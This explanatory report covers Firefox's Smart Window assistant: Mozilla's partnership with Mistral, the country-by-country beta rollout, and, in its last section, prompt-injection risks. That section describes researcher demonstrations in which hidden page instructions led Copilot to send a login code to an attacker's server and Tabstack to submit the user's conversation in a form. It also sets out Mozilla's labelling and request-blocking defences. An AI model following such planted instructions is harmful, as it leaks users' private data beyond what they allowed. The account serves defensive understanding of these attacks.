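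The evidence about hosting is mixed. Mistral's statement that "partners like Mistral agree to zero data retention" makes most sense if Mistral's own servers receive the prompts, since otherwise it would have no prompts to delete. Mistral also sells access to Small 4 through its own service.

Other clues suggest that the model runs on Google's servers. The setup notes for Smart Window's server point to Google's Vertex AI, where Mozilla also tested its candidates for Shake to Summarize. Google Cloud's *Mistral AI models* shows that Google rents out several of Mistral's models, including Mistral Small 3.1, a predecessor of Small 4. eWeek's *Firefox 155 Expands AI, but Enterprise Controls Still Have Mobile Gaps* describes the phone summaries as running on "Mozilla-hosted" services, but Mozilla could be hosting them on machines it doesn't own. A user in Lyon who picks Mistral's model therefore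 can't tell whether the question goes to a French company's server or to one of Google's.

Later interviews haven't settled any of this. The French trade site BDM interviewed Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, for *Nous devons donner aux internautes une raison de redécouvrir Firefox*, published on 2 November 2026. The interview is mainly about Firefox's new design, and none of its nine questions is about Mistral.

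### What Mistral gains

Mistral mostly sells to organisations. Its website features customers including the chip-equipment maker ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM, the bank HSBC and the energy company TotalEnergies. In the September post, Mistral said that it has traditionally focused on businesses and that working with Firefox would let it reach consumers.

Mistral already had a consumer chatbot, Le Chat, but people have to seek it out and form a habit of using it. In Smart Window, the model is already next to the page someone is reading. Mistral's first argument for the deal was that "Open technology needs open distribution". This fairly describes its problem, because anyone may download Small 4 but hardly anyone has a home computer that can run it.

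Mozilla's privacy rules mean that Mistral won't get users' conversations to improve its models, a usual benefit of a consumer product, so it gains only reach, reputation and possibly fees.

Firefox gives Mistral a familiar example to show governments and investors who want a European alternative to American AI. Fees probably weren't the main attraction, because a model priced at cents per million words won't earn much from a beta in three countries compared with what Mistral had just raised from investors. Eight days before the announcement, it raised €3 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The deal valued the company at more than €21 billion, including the new money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, called it Europe's largest equity round for a technology company.

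### What "sovereign AI" means here

Sovereign AI usually means AI that a country, region or organisation can use and control without depending on a foreign company or government. The worry is that if a hospital or tax office relies on a model in another country, the supplier could raise the price or withdraw the service, and a foreign court could demand the data.

Mistral makes a wider political case for European AI on its policy site. It argues that Europe has strong universities and research institutions but needs closer cooperation between researchers and companies, and simpler procedures for people who move there to work. It also says Europe has a chance to attract AI experts as other regions become "less open or predictable". Mistral hires such experts, so it would benefit directly from these policies.

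The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund also backed the idea by co-leading Mistral's September funding round, according to Stanciuc. The other lead investor was South Korea's Samsung Electronics (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). Foreign investment doesn't by itself give Samsung control over Mistral's models, but it shows that "sovereign" doesn't mean wholly European.

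Smart Window meets only part of the definition. Mistral, a French company, made the model, and the model's weights are open, so a French institution could keep running its own copy whatever Mistral or Mozilla did later. But Mozilla is an American company, and a question typed in France still passes through its server and may go on to Google's cloud. Mozilla also decides whether the model stays in the menu.

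An organisation that wanted real control could run Mistral Small 4 on its own machines and connect it as a custom model, but that wouldn't require a partnership between Mozilla and Mistral.

Mistral uses the term more loosely with consumers. It promises to put "sovereign AI in everyone's hands" and describes this as technology "rooted in user control, transparency and open innovation". An American open-weight model could have these good qualities too.

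### What Mozilla gains

Mozilla gains a European partner for its European launch. Rudra points out that none of the three models available at the start of the beta came from a European lab. Launching without one would have been awkward in France, where Firefox is marketed partly on its independence from large technology companies.

France is also a sensible place to start. According to BDM, Firefox has an especially loyal following there and is still one of the three or four most used browsers. On 29 September, 13 days after the Mistral announcement, Mozilla introduced its biggest redesign of Firefox since 2021, as part of an effort to win back the general public. An assistant that works in French and uses a French model gives Mozilla something besides the redesign to offer the French public, though the quality of the model's French is still unproven.

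The deal fits an alliance Mozilla had been building for months. In March 2026, Mozilla and the Montreal research institute Mila announced a partnership on "open source and sovereign AI capabilities". Mila (2026) called it Mozilla's first with a major AI research lab and said the first project would include private ways for AI agents to store memories. In both partnerships, Mozilla presents itself as an ally of people who don't want a few companies or countries to control AI.

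The deal does less to reduce Mozilla's dependence on large technology companies. Mistral's model apparently replaced an OpenAI model that was also open-weight, so Mozilla could have kept using the OpenAI model even if OpenAI had objected. Google's closed model remains, and it is the one Mozilla would find hardest to keep without its maker's cooperation.

Mozilla depends financially on Google, whose payments for search have long been its largest source of income. It isn't clear that Smart Window will help replace that income, because Mozilla offers it for free and has to pay for each answer, whichever company's model generates it.

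### Can an independent browser keep AI competition open?

Mozilla argues that AI companies used to compete mainly over which model was best, and now also compete over which models people can reach and through which products. A company that owns the browser, the search engine and the model can put its own model in front of everyone, and a rival with a better model might never get the chance to show it. A browser company with no model of its own has less reason to favour one, so it can offer several and let people switch. Mozilla concludes that Mistral "can reach Firefox users without owning the browser".

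The history of search supports the first half of this. Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin* describes how Chrome's combined box for addresses and searches encouraged people to search more, which made the browser an excellent investment for Google. As Chrome grew, Google used its influence to make the web easier to index, search and fill with advertisements. AI companies have since drawn the same lesson and begun building browsers. Josh Miller, chief executive of The Browser Company, expected chat interfaces to increasingly call up web pages for their users, and a company that controlled the chat would then control much of what people saw.

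Mozilla is worried about the advantage that rival browsers give their built-in AI assistants. Google offers Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft offers Copilot in Edge, and OpenAI built a browser around ChatGPT. People using these browsers can still visit a competing assistant's website, but the built-in assistant is already there and has access to the page they are viewing.

According to PC Gamer's *Mozilla says Microsoft goes too far with Copilot*, Mozilla objected to Microsoft installing a Copilot app automatically and adding a hard-to-reassign Copilot key to keyboards. Mozilla also accused Microsoft of sending people back to Edge after they had chosen another browser. Mozilla has an interest in making these complaints because it competes with Edge, but such practices can give a company's assistant an advantage that has little to do with quality.

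But Firefox is a weak counterweight. Every's *The AI browsers that made it into our daily workflow* puts Chrome's worldwide share at more than 70%. Firefox shares the rest with Safari, Edge and every other browser, and Mozilla gave no figure for Firefox's share when it announced the partnership. Only some Firefox users can open Smart Window, fewer will choose to, and those who do may pick another model. If one in ten Firefox users in France tried it and a third of them chose Mistral, only about 3% of Firefox users in France would be using Mistral's model, and a far smaller share of all browser users there.

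Even a small share of Firefox's users could be a useful audience for Mistral. Firefox can also show that a browser assistant works with models from competing companies, which would make it harder for a larger rival to claim that an assistant must be tied to one company's models for technical reasons. But this will only change the market if users, regulators or larger browser makers act on it.

Including Google's and Alibaba's models on the menu makes Mozilla's claim about choice more believable, since offering only one supplier would be an odd way to promote competition. It also makes it harder to call Smart Window an alternative to Big Tech, because someone who picks Fast is using Google's model. Mistral's model was apparently added only because OpenAI's was removed.

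Mozilla is therefore a gatekeeper too, though a gentler one than its larger rivals. An AI company that wants to reach most Smart Window users has to win one of three places, and Mozilla decides who gets them without publishing its test results or the terms of its deals. Mozilla's argument will be tested when a better or cheaper model than Mistral's appears. If Mozilla swaps models freely, suppliers will have to compete for its users. But if the contract protects Mistral's place, or if Mozilla comes to rely on Mistral's money as it has on Google's, its incentives would look much more like those of the companies it criticises.

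### How others reacted

Early coverage was friendly and closely followed the companies' own account. In Japan, 窓の杜's *「Firefox」がフランス企業のAIモデル「Mistral Small 4」を導入、「Smart Window」で利用可能に* (2026) presented the deal in its headline as an AI option that doesn't depend on Big Tech. The site described Mistral as a European alternative to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that pays particular attention to languages other than English.

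Mozilla opened the beta to French users and supported the language, and it could have done both with the models it already had. Belfiore's headline therefore gave Mistral too much credit for bringing Firefox's assistant to France, a first in Europe. Mistral's involvement made the launch more newsworthy in France, which was presumably one reason for involving it.

Rudra was the most enthusiastic, writing that the support for French isn't "some half-baked job" and recommending Smart Window to people who want help with research but don't want to set up an AI tool themselves. Rudra noticed that Mistral promoted the deal as sovereign AI for consumers, while Mozilla promoted it as a partnership between an independent browser and a leading European lab. But Rudra doesn't address who pays or where the model runs, and reports no test of the assistant in French.

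## Where is Smart Window available, and have the UK and Germany followed?

Smart Window is available in beta in the United States, Canada and France. Mozilla doesn't appear to have launched it in the UK or Germany as of 5 December 2026. Its target for both countries was "later this year", so it has until the end of December.

### The rollout so far

The beta began in the US and Canada with Firefox 150. Mozilla released that version on 21 April 2026, according to MDN's *Firefox 150 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026). laustin told testers that Mozilla was at first inviting only a small number of people from its waitlist. In late May, It's FOSS was still calling it a limited beta.

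| Date in 2026 | Firefox version | What changed | Who it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | 150 | The beta began | Some users in the US and Canada |
| 1 September | 155 | Mozilla opened the beta more widely and added France | "All users" in the US, Canada and France |
| 16 September | No new version | Mozilla and Mistral announced Mistral Small 4 | Users in the same three countries |
| 24–25 September | No new version | News sites reported a wider release | More users |
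| 27 October | 159 | Mozilla added form filling and page alerts | Users in the US and Canada, in English |
| 24 November | 161 | No reported change to Smart Window | The same three countries, as far as is known |
| 2 December | 161.0.1 | Bug fixes only | The same three countries, as far as is known |

In its September notes for Firefox 155, Mozilla wrote that Smart Window was now available for "all users" in the three countries. But it added under the same item that the feature was part of a "progressive roll out", meaning that some people would get it before others. That phrase may apply only to the new functions listed there, though about a week later Mozilla still described Smart Window itself as an early beta that it would release gradually.

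The news coverage also suggests that many people were still waiting for Smart Window. Sneddon's (2026) headline, *Firefox 155 brings Smart Window to US, fixes Linux sleep bug*, presented the US launch as new, although some Americans had been using the feature since April. More than three weeks later, Mozilla was expanding the beta again, according to *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (Linuxiac, 2026) and *Firefox expands Smart Window beta rollout* (Cubbins, 2026). Cubbins described this as an expansion to more users, which need not mean more countries. "All users" therefore probably described who would eventually get Smart Window, not who had it on 1 September.

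Mistral's model reached users. In the forum thread that bkidane started, one user welcomed Mistral Small 4 as an option, then complained about the shadow Smart Window casts over web pages.

In October, Mozilla launched form filling and page alerts for Smart Window users in the US and Canada, but not for those in France.

### Have the UK and Germany followed?

In August, a user in bkidane's thread looked forward to seeing Smart Window outside North America. Someone replying on Mozilla's behalf said it planned to launch in France in September, the UK and Germany later in 2026, and other major European markets in 2027. Mistral's statement in September matched this plan.

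France arrived on time, which makes the rest of the plan more believable. But there is no sign that Mozilla has carried out the next step:

- **Firefox 161, released on 24 November.** *Firefox 161* (2026), a detailed list of changes on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, has no entry for Smart Window. It does include the arrival of Firefox's weather widget in Russia, Hong Kong, Iraq and Greenland, so a new country for Smart Window would probably have made the list.
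- **British coverage.** Sneddon (2026), in *Firefox 161 brings classic theme options, smarter VPN*, describes the version as a set of minor refinements and doesn't mention Smart Window. Sneddon writes for a British site, whose readers would have wanted to know about a UK launch.
- **Firefox 161.0.1, released on 2 December.** Mozilla listed only bug fixes.

Mozilla had launched Smart Window's price tracking and back-in-stock alerts only in the US and Canada when the German site ComputerBase reported on them on 28 October. The headline of Schäfer's report, *Mozilla Firefox 159*, mentioned both features, so German readers could easily assume they can now use them.

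The lack of any reported launch is weaker evidence than a statement from Mozilla that there hasn't been one. Mozilla doesn't always keep its pages up to date. In early November, bkidane's post still described Smart Window as a beta in English for people in the US and Canada, two months after France had joined. The public roadmap, which Mozilla last updated on 7 October, lists functions but no countries or launch dates.

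Mozilla also seems able to give more people access to Smart Window without releasing a new version of Firefox. MDN's *Firefox 161 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) dates Firefox 161 to 24 November, twelve weeks and six versions after Firefox 155. On that two-week schedule, no new version was due on 24 September, when the wider release made the news. Mozilla could therefore have started a small test in Britain or Germany without mentioning it in any release notes. A user in either country who finds "New Smart Window" in Firefox's main menu can take that as evidence that they have access.

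If Mozilla keeps to the two-week schedule, the next versions are due around 8 and 22 December. A launch with either would meet the target.

Until then, people in the UK and Germany can't connect a custom model, because that option is inside Smart Window. They can still use Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, in the ordinary sidebar.

### How a staged release works

In a staged release, having the latest Firefox isn't enough to get the feature. A user has to meet several conditions:

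1. **Version.** The user needs Firefox 150 or later on a desktop computer in the US or Canada, and 155 or later in France.
2. **Country.** Mozilla has opened the beta in those three countries.
3. **Browser language.** In September, Mozilla limited Smart Window to browsers set to US English, Canadian English or French. This is the language of Firefox's own menus, not of the web pages the user reads.
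4. **Gradual activation.** Mozilla makes the feature available to some eligible users first and adds the others later.
5. **Account and consent.** The user signs in to a Mozilla account and accepts the Smart Window terms.
6. **Settings.** The user hasn't blocked Smart Window in AI Controls.

The fourth condition causes the most confusion because users can't do much about it. Suppose a million people in France meet the other conditions. Mozilla might start with 50,000 of them, look for crashes and complaints, and then raise the number in steps. Two neighbours in Lyon with identical computers could get Smart Window weeks apart. (These numbers are only an illustration, since Mozilla doesn't publish its own.)

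One user in bkidane's thread updated to Firefox 159, read Mozilla's article promoting the new Smart Window features and couldn't find them. The user looked for a fix in the settings and then in Firefox's hidden configuration page. They blamed the gradual release and asked Mozilla to clearly label gradually released features. The gradual release may be the reason, but the user didn't mention their country or browser language, and either could also have made the features unavailable to them.

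Mozilla labels some of these features as a "progressive roll out" in its notes for Firefox 153 and 155, with a short explanation. The user's complaint was about a separate promotional article, which more people probably read.

According to a reply in the same thread, people in the US and Canada who don't see Smart Window in the menu probably have to enable it first through a page on the Firefox website. In September, Mozilla was still inviting people to join the waitlist for early access.

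### Who qualifies in practice?

Country and browser language are separate conditions, so some people meet one and not the other. The last column of this table is inferred from Mozilla's lists:

| User | Country included? | Browser language included? | Can they get Smart Window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in Montreal with Firefox in French | Yes | Yes | Probably, since Firefox 155 |
| An American in Paris with Firefox in US English | Yes | Yes | Probably |
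| A French speaker in Brussels with Firefox in French | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Someone in Leeds with Firefox in US English | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A Briton in Lyon with Firefox in British English | Yes | No | Probably not, unless they change the language |
| Someone in Berlin with Firefox in German | No | No | No |

The Brussels and Leeds cases are the least certain. Mozilla lists the countries and languages separately and doesn't explain how Firefox checks them together. Both users would get in if Firefox checked only the language, but Mozilla has consistently described the beta as open to people in particular countries. It also announced a launch in France, not for French speakers, so a Belgian can't count on having access.

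It's also unclear how Mozilla determines which country a user is in, or whether a Parisian would lose Smart Window on a trip to Brussels. If Smart Window became unavailable to someone who had made it their default, Firefox would open a Classic Window instead.

Because of the language condition, a Briton who moves to France still can't use Smart Window with Firefox set to British English, even though the assistant already answers in English. Switching to US English would meet the condition as Mozilla wrote it in September.

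### Why go country by country?

Mozilla says it releases features gradually because early feedback helps it catch bugs and improve the features before everyone has them. It hasn't explained why France came before the UK and Germany, so the possible reasons below are inferences.

Language is a good explanation for Germany's wait. Besides a model that writes German, a launch there would need the small model that sorts questions into chats and searches to understand German requests. The filters meant to keep health and money out of Memories would have to work on browsing in German, and Mozilla would have to translate the menus and help pages. It had a French help page ready weeks before Firefox 155, so a German one may be an early sign of a launch.

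None of this explains why Smart Window hasn't launched in the UK, where the assistant could already run in English. Running costs might be the reason, since each new country adds to Mozilla's expenses before it brings in any money, but Mozilla hasn't said that cost affected the order of countries.

According to Mozilla's *More reasons to love Firefox*, Firefox's free VPN, which hides a user's IP address from the sites they visit, launched in March 2026 in the US, France, Germany and the UK together, with 50 gigabytes of data a month for each user. Like Smart Window, the VPN costs money to run, so cost doesn't always force Mozilla to start with fewer countries. But a VPN depends much less on language, which fits the idea that Smart Window's launch in Germany is waiting for the assistant to work well in German.

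The GDPR applies in both France and Germany, and the UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Legal work could help explain why Smart Window reached France more than four months after the US and Canada. It probably explains less of Germany's wait, because Mozilla has presumably already done most of that work for France.

Mozilla may have wanted to try Smart Window in one European country before adding two more. That would fit its stated reason for gradual releases and explain why the UK has to wait even though it needs no translation.

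### Is it still a beta?

Mozilla called Smart Window an "early beta" in September and hasn't announced a finished version since. Thurrott described the August updates as coming "ahead of general release", and the functions Mozilla added in October were also in beta.

The word "beta" can mislead Firefox users because Mozilla also publishes a test version of the whole browser called Firefox Beta. Smart Window has not required that version since April. It is now part of ordinary Firefox, and "beta" means that Mozilla considers this one feature unfinished.

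Smart Window is still in beta, even though it is open to "all users" in three countries, and a launch in the UK or Germany wouldn't change that. Mozilla hasn't given a date for the general release or said what has to improve first.

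## Can a web page mislead the assistant, and what protects the user?

A web page can mislead the Smart Window assistant with false information or with text that the model mistakes for instructions. Mozilla restricts what the assistant can do after it reads a page, and anyone can inspect many of those restrictions in Firefox's public code. The restrictions limit the harm a hostile page can do, but they can't guarantee that the model will ignore it.

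### How a page can give a model instructions

A prompt combines the user's request with the page's text, and the model can't reliably tell which words came from the user. If a sentence on the page looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The page's author doesn't need access to the user's chat and can hide the sentence from human readers.

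A shop selling headphones could hide an instruction on its product page telling AI assistants to recommend that pair. If a shopper asked the assistant to compare the page with a rival's, it might then praise the first shop's headphones for no good reason. That would be unfair to the rival but do little harm, since the shopper could still read both pages.

The risk grows when the assistant has access to more data. Under the same-origin policy, browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* lists preventing such leaks as one of the main security goals for Google's own AI features. But Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that an assistant that reads several sites for the user can carry data between them. In the headphones chat, the prompt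 containing the first shop's hidden instruction might also include the rival's price, a page from last week and a Memory about the shopper's interest in running, none of which the shop could collect itself.

To steal the information, the shop would also need a way to receive it. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data to an attacker. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Opening a web page can be enough to send data, because the page's address can contain the stolen information and the site's owner receives the address.

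Form filling increases the risk further because it is meant to move text from the user's tabs to someone else's page. The user still has to submit the form, but a website's code can usually read a field as soon as it contains text, so the site may get a private detail before the user submits anything.

### What researchers have shown

Firefox's older sidebar chatbots have already had this problem. In October 2025, the security company ERNW found a way to steal a login code through one of them, which it describes in *Vulnerability Disclosure* on its blog, Insinuator. ERNW built a page about ducks and put an instruction in its unusually long title. When the user clicked Firefox's summary button, Firefox pasted the title into the prompt for Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot, which had access to the user's email, followed the instruction, found the code in a subject line and sent it to a server ERNW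 controlled.

ERNW blamed the way Firefox built the prompt. Chatbots tend to follow instructions in a user's message more readily than those in a web page, and Firefox had put the page's title, which a stranger could write, into the user's message. Mozilla now limits the title's length. ERNW thinks this makes a successful attack very unlikely but doesn't remove the underlying cause. It couldn't repeat its original test because the summary button no longer worked properly with Copilot. ERNW published its findings on 16 June 2026, almost eight months after telling Mozilla.

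Mozilla's developers discussed a similar weakness in the bug report *are Firefox AI summaries vulnerable to prompt injection?* One of them expected little worse than pranks, such as a page that replaces its own summary. Another participant then got chatbots to visit outside sites and save data in their memory of the user. Mozilla's patch in Firefox 148 cleaned up the text that Firefox sends to the chatbots, but the developers acknowledged that this "does not solve prompt injection".

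In May 2026, Brave, which makes a rival browser, tested an attack on Tabstack, a Mozilla online service that lets AI agents browse websites. Tabstack is separate from Smart Window. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reports that researchers hid instructions on a page and asked Tabstack to summarise it. Instead of writing the summary, Tabstack opened a form on another site, filled it in with the conversation so far and submitted it without asking for confirmation.

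Mozilla's Tabstack team confirmed the problem the next day and by 1 June had a fix, which Brave checked. The team's *Hardening AI Web Agents* accepts that nobody can guarantee a language model is completely immune, and argues for limiting what an agent can do. Smart Window can't submit forms, so this attack wouldn't work there in the same way. But the user's request was as ordinary as those Mozilla suggests for Smart Window.

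Other companies have had similar trouble. Brave's researchers also tested Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which accepts screenshots, and found that an image could contain instructions invisible to people. They concluded that the problem affects AI browsers as a category, in a passage that Willison quotes. *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk* (Underhill, 2025) reports that the security company Tenable found seven flaws in ChatGPT, which attackers could combine to steal private data and keep an attack going across sessions.

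OpenAI says it trains its models to resist such attacks, runs automated monitors that it can update quickly, and asks users to approve certain links. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI acknowledges that hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) responded to the security chief's account of the defences for OpenAI's Atlas browser. He remained sceptical of browser agents in general but thought OpenAI was taking the problem seriously.

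The researchers demonstrated the attacks on the sidebar and Tabstack with pages they had designed for the purpose. These demonstrations prove that a page can take control of an assistant, but they don't show how often an attack would succeed or how often ordinary users encounter one. They also don't show whether the same pages would work against Smart Window, which builds its prompts differently.

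### How Mozilla limits the damage

Mozilla's safety page lists three defences against prompt injection. Mozilla reduces the places where hostile text can enter a prompt, tracks what each chat contains so it can restrict the assistant, and uses techniques to separate instructions from data. The page gives few details, but Firefox's code and its developers' notes give many more.

ERNW used a page title in its attack, and the assistant sees page titles constantly. Firefox shortens each title to 100 characters and tags it as untrusted web data. Mozilla also tells the model how to treat such text. Mozilla acknowledges in its notes that shortening the titles limits the risk but doesn't remove it.

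To keep track of a chat, Firefox gives it two labels, "private data" and "untrusted input". A search of the user's history adds the first. Reading a web page adds both, because Firefox loads the page with the user's logins and anyone could have written the text. An older copy of Mozilla's code then applies these rules when the model asks to read a page:

| What the chat contains | Page open in a Smart Window tab | Page the user has mentioned | Any other page |
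|---|---|---|---|
| Private data only | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Untrusted input only | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Both | Allow | Allow | Block |

The assistant can always read an open tab, because reading it doesn't make a new request to a website and so can't send anything to an attacker. The rule in the bottom right corner removes the third part of Willison's trifecta. If the headphones page contains an instruction to open another address with the rival's price in it, Firefox should block the request, even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

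The labels take effect only after a batch of requests finishes, so the assistant can open five sneaker pages from the user's history together. A hidden instruction on one of them can't then make it open a sixth. But even if the user then asks about another page from their history, Firefox may refuse to open it until they mention it or open it themselves.

Firefox never removes a label from a chat, according to the notes in Mozilla's code, and it saves the labels with the conversation. Chats saved before Mozilla added this feature reopen without labels. A new chat starts without the labels or any hostile text from the old one, so starting one is a sensible precaution after asking about an unfamiliar website.

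The older code made an exception for web searches, which it always allowed because Mozilla assumed the search provider was trustworthy. If the model wrote the query, a hostile page could have led it to include something private, though this would have gone to the search company rather than to the page's author. Mozilla has since moved most searches to Exa and greatly expanded the code for the assistant's tools, so the current rules may differ.

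Mozilla has also written a stricter check that lets the page-reading tool open only addresses the user has made available through the current tab or a mention. Mozilla's *Phase 2 POC* reproduces a test in which the check allowed a page on the approved list and blocked a phishing address that wasn't. Mozilla added this code in Firefox 148 but left connecting it to the Smart Window interface for later. Mozilla's *Security Policy Authorship Guide* says the check runs whenever the assistant tries to use a tool. The rules come with Firefox, and users can't rewrite them.

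If Firefox applied the stricter check to every page, the assistant couldn't reopen a recipe page from yesterday, because that page is neither open nor mentioned. The rules in the table fit better with what Mozilla says the assistant can do. The published code doesn't make clear how the current version of Firefox combines the check and the rules.

Firefox also checks links against its lists of trusted addresses, according to a later copy of Mozilla's notes. Links in an answer could also leak private data. If a hostile page got the model to put a private detail into a link, the user would send that detail to the attacker by clicking it.

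If the stricter check runs into an error, Firefox blocks the request. But a hidden setting, browser.ml.security.enabled, can turn off this layer of protection. Mozilla's developers describe it as a switch for development and emergencies. The setting is on by default, and users are safer leaving it on.

Outsiders can verify some of Mozilla's other safeguards better than others:

| Safeguard | What the public code shows | What rests on Mozilla's word |
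|---|---|---|
| No access to passwords, payment details, unread emails or files | The tools accept only ordinary web addresses, which rules out local files | The rest of the list |
| Limited access to tabs and history | Each request returns at most 15 tabs or 15 history results | That the limits are enough, since a model can make several requests |
| Filters for sensitive Memories | Firefox asks a model to remove them | How many the filter misses |
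| Refusal of harmful requests | Mozilla gives the models a list of things to refuse | How well the models did in its tests |

The ban on unread emails does not cover visible emails, which Mozilla's spring instructions to the models listed among the things the assistant may read. An email open in a tab can contain both private information and a stranger's instructions, so it deserves as much caution as an unfamiliar web page.

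Mozilla's broader security work mostly addresses faults in the browser's code. In spring 2026, it used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to find and help fix hundreds of hidden vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Mozilla can repair such faults permanently, but prompt injection would remain possible even in a browser with no bugs because it exploits the way a model reads text.

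### Does the choice of model matter?

Some of these defences probably depend on the choice of model. Firefox itself decides whether to open a page, so that protection should be the same with any model. But the tag on untrusted text helps only if it affects how the model handles that text. Brave argues that less powerful models are worse at telling hostile instructions from real ones, which is a reason to expect differences between the models on Mozilla's list.

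Mozilla's safety evaluations don't show whether a model can resist a hostile page. They measure how often it refuses harmful requests, and Mozilla's help pages don't include the results. A model could refuse every request for help with making a weapon and still follow an instruction hidden on a shopping page.

Mozilla's instructions add to whatever caution the model's maker has trained into it. In the spring, Mozilla told Alibaba's and OpenAI's models to refuse requests involving weapons, hate speech or the exposure of private information, among other things, and to offer crisis resources to anyone who asked about suicide. The instructions to Alibaba's model also said that a disclaimer doesn't make harmful content acceptable.

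Users can't pick a safer model for web answers or form filling, even though both features read text written by strangers. With web answers, the user may not have seen the pages first, so a hostile page only has to appear in the search results.

Users who choose a custom model are responsible for more of their own protection. Mozilla hasn't tested how the model handles harmful requests, and any safeguards on Mozilla's server don't apply. Firefox's own rules about opening pages should still work, since they are part of the browser.

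Running the custom model at home keeps the chat from an outside provider but doesn't prevent prompt injection. Brave demonstrated this with Cotypist, a Mac program that uses a local model to suggest the user's next words. While someone was typing about the weather in London, an instruction in a local document made Cotypist suggest "BANANA". Brave also got it to suggest the user's login details. The possible damage was limited because the user has to accept each suggestion. A local model in Smart Window would have access to browsing history and could send Firefox requests to open pages, so the user's safety would depend much more on the browser's rules.

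### Mistakes without an attacker

The assistant can also get things wrong when every page is honest, because it may summarise only part of an article. A tester found a limit of about 10,000 characters, which the older code confirms. If an article is twice that long and corrects an early claim near the end, the summary may repeat the claim and leave out the correction. The reader would have no reason to suspect this without scrolling through the article.

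Some of Mozilla's spring instructions to Alibaba's model look like responses to mistakes in testing. The model must not invent web addresses, announce a search and then fail to run it, or claim to have saved something to Memories, which it can't do during a chat. It must also look up live information such as prices and weather, even if it gave a similar figure earlier. These instructions probably make such errors less common, but a model can fail to follow them, just as it can mistakenly follow instructions on a hostile page.

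The rules for citations have a similar weakness. Mozilla tells the model to link each fact it takes from a page to that page's exact address. Firefox can check whether it recognizes the address, but not whether the page supports the sentence. An answer could list a pair of headphones' battery life as 40 hours and link to a real review that lists it as 30. The user can catch this only by opening the link and finding the figure.

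After a web search, the model must base its answer only on the results and the user's Memories. This should make it invent less, but the answer then depends heavily on the quality of the pages. If the top results all repeat a false rumour, the assistant may repeat it too, with accurate links to those pages. The sources are therefore more useful for checking an answer than as a reason to believe it.

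None of the attacks above measured this kind of error, and the try-out by It's FOSS covered too few questions to give an error rate. Mozilla invites users to report answers that are wrong, misleading or harmful, and deletes the reports after a year, according to its page *Send feedback about Smart Window*. The reports could help Mozilla find particular faults, but they would understate how often the assistant is wrong, because people can only report the mistakes they notice.
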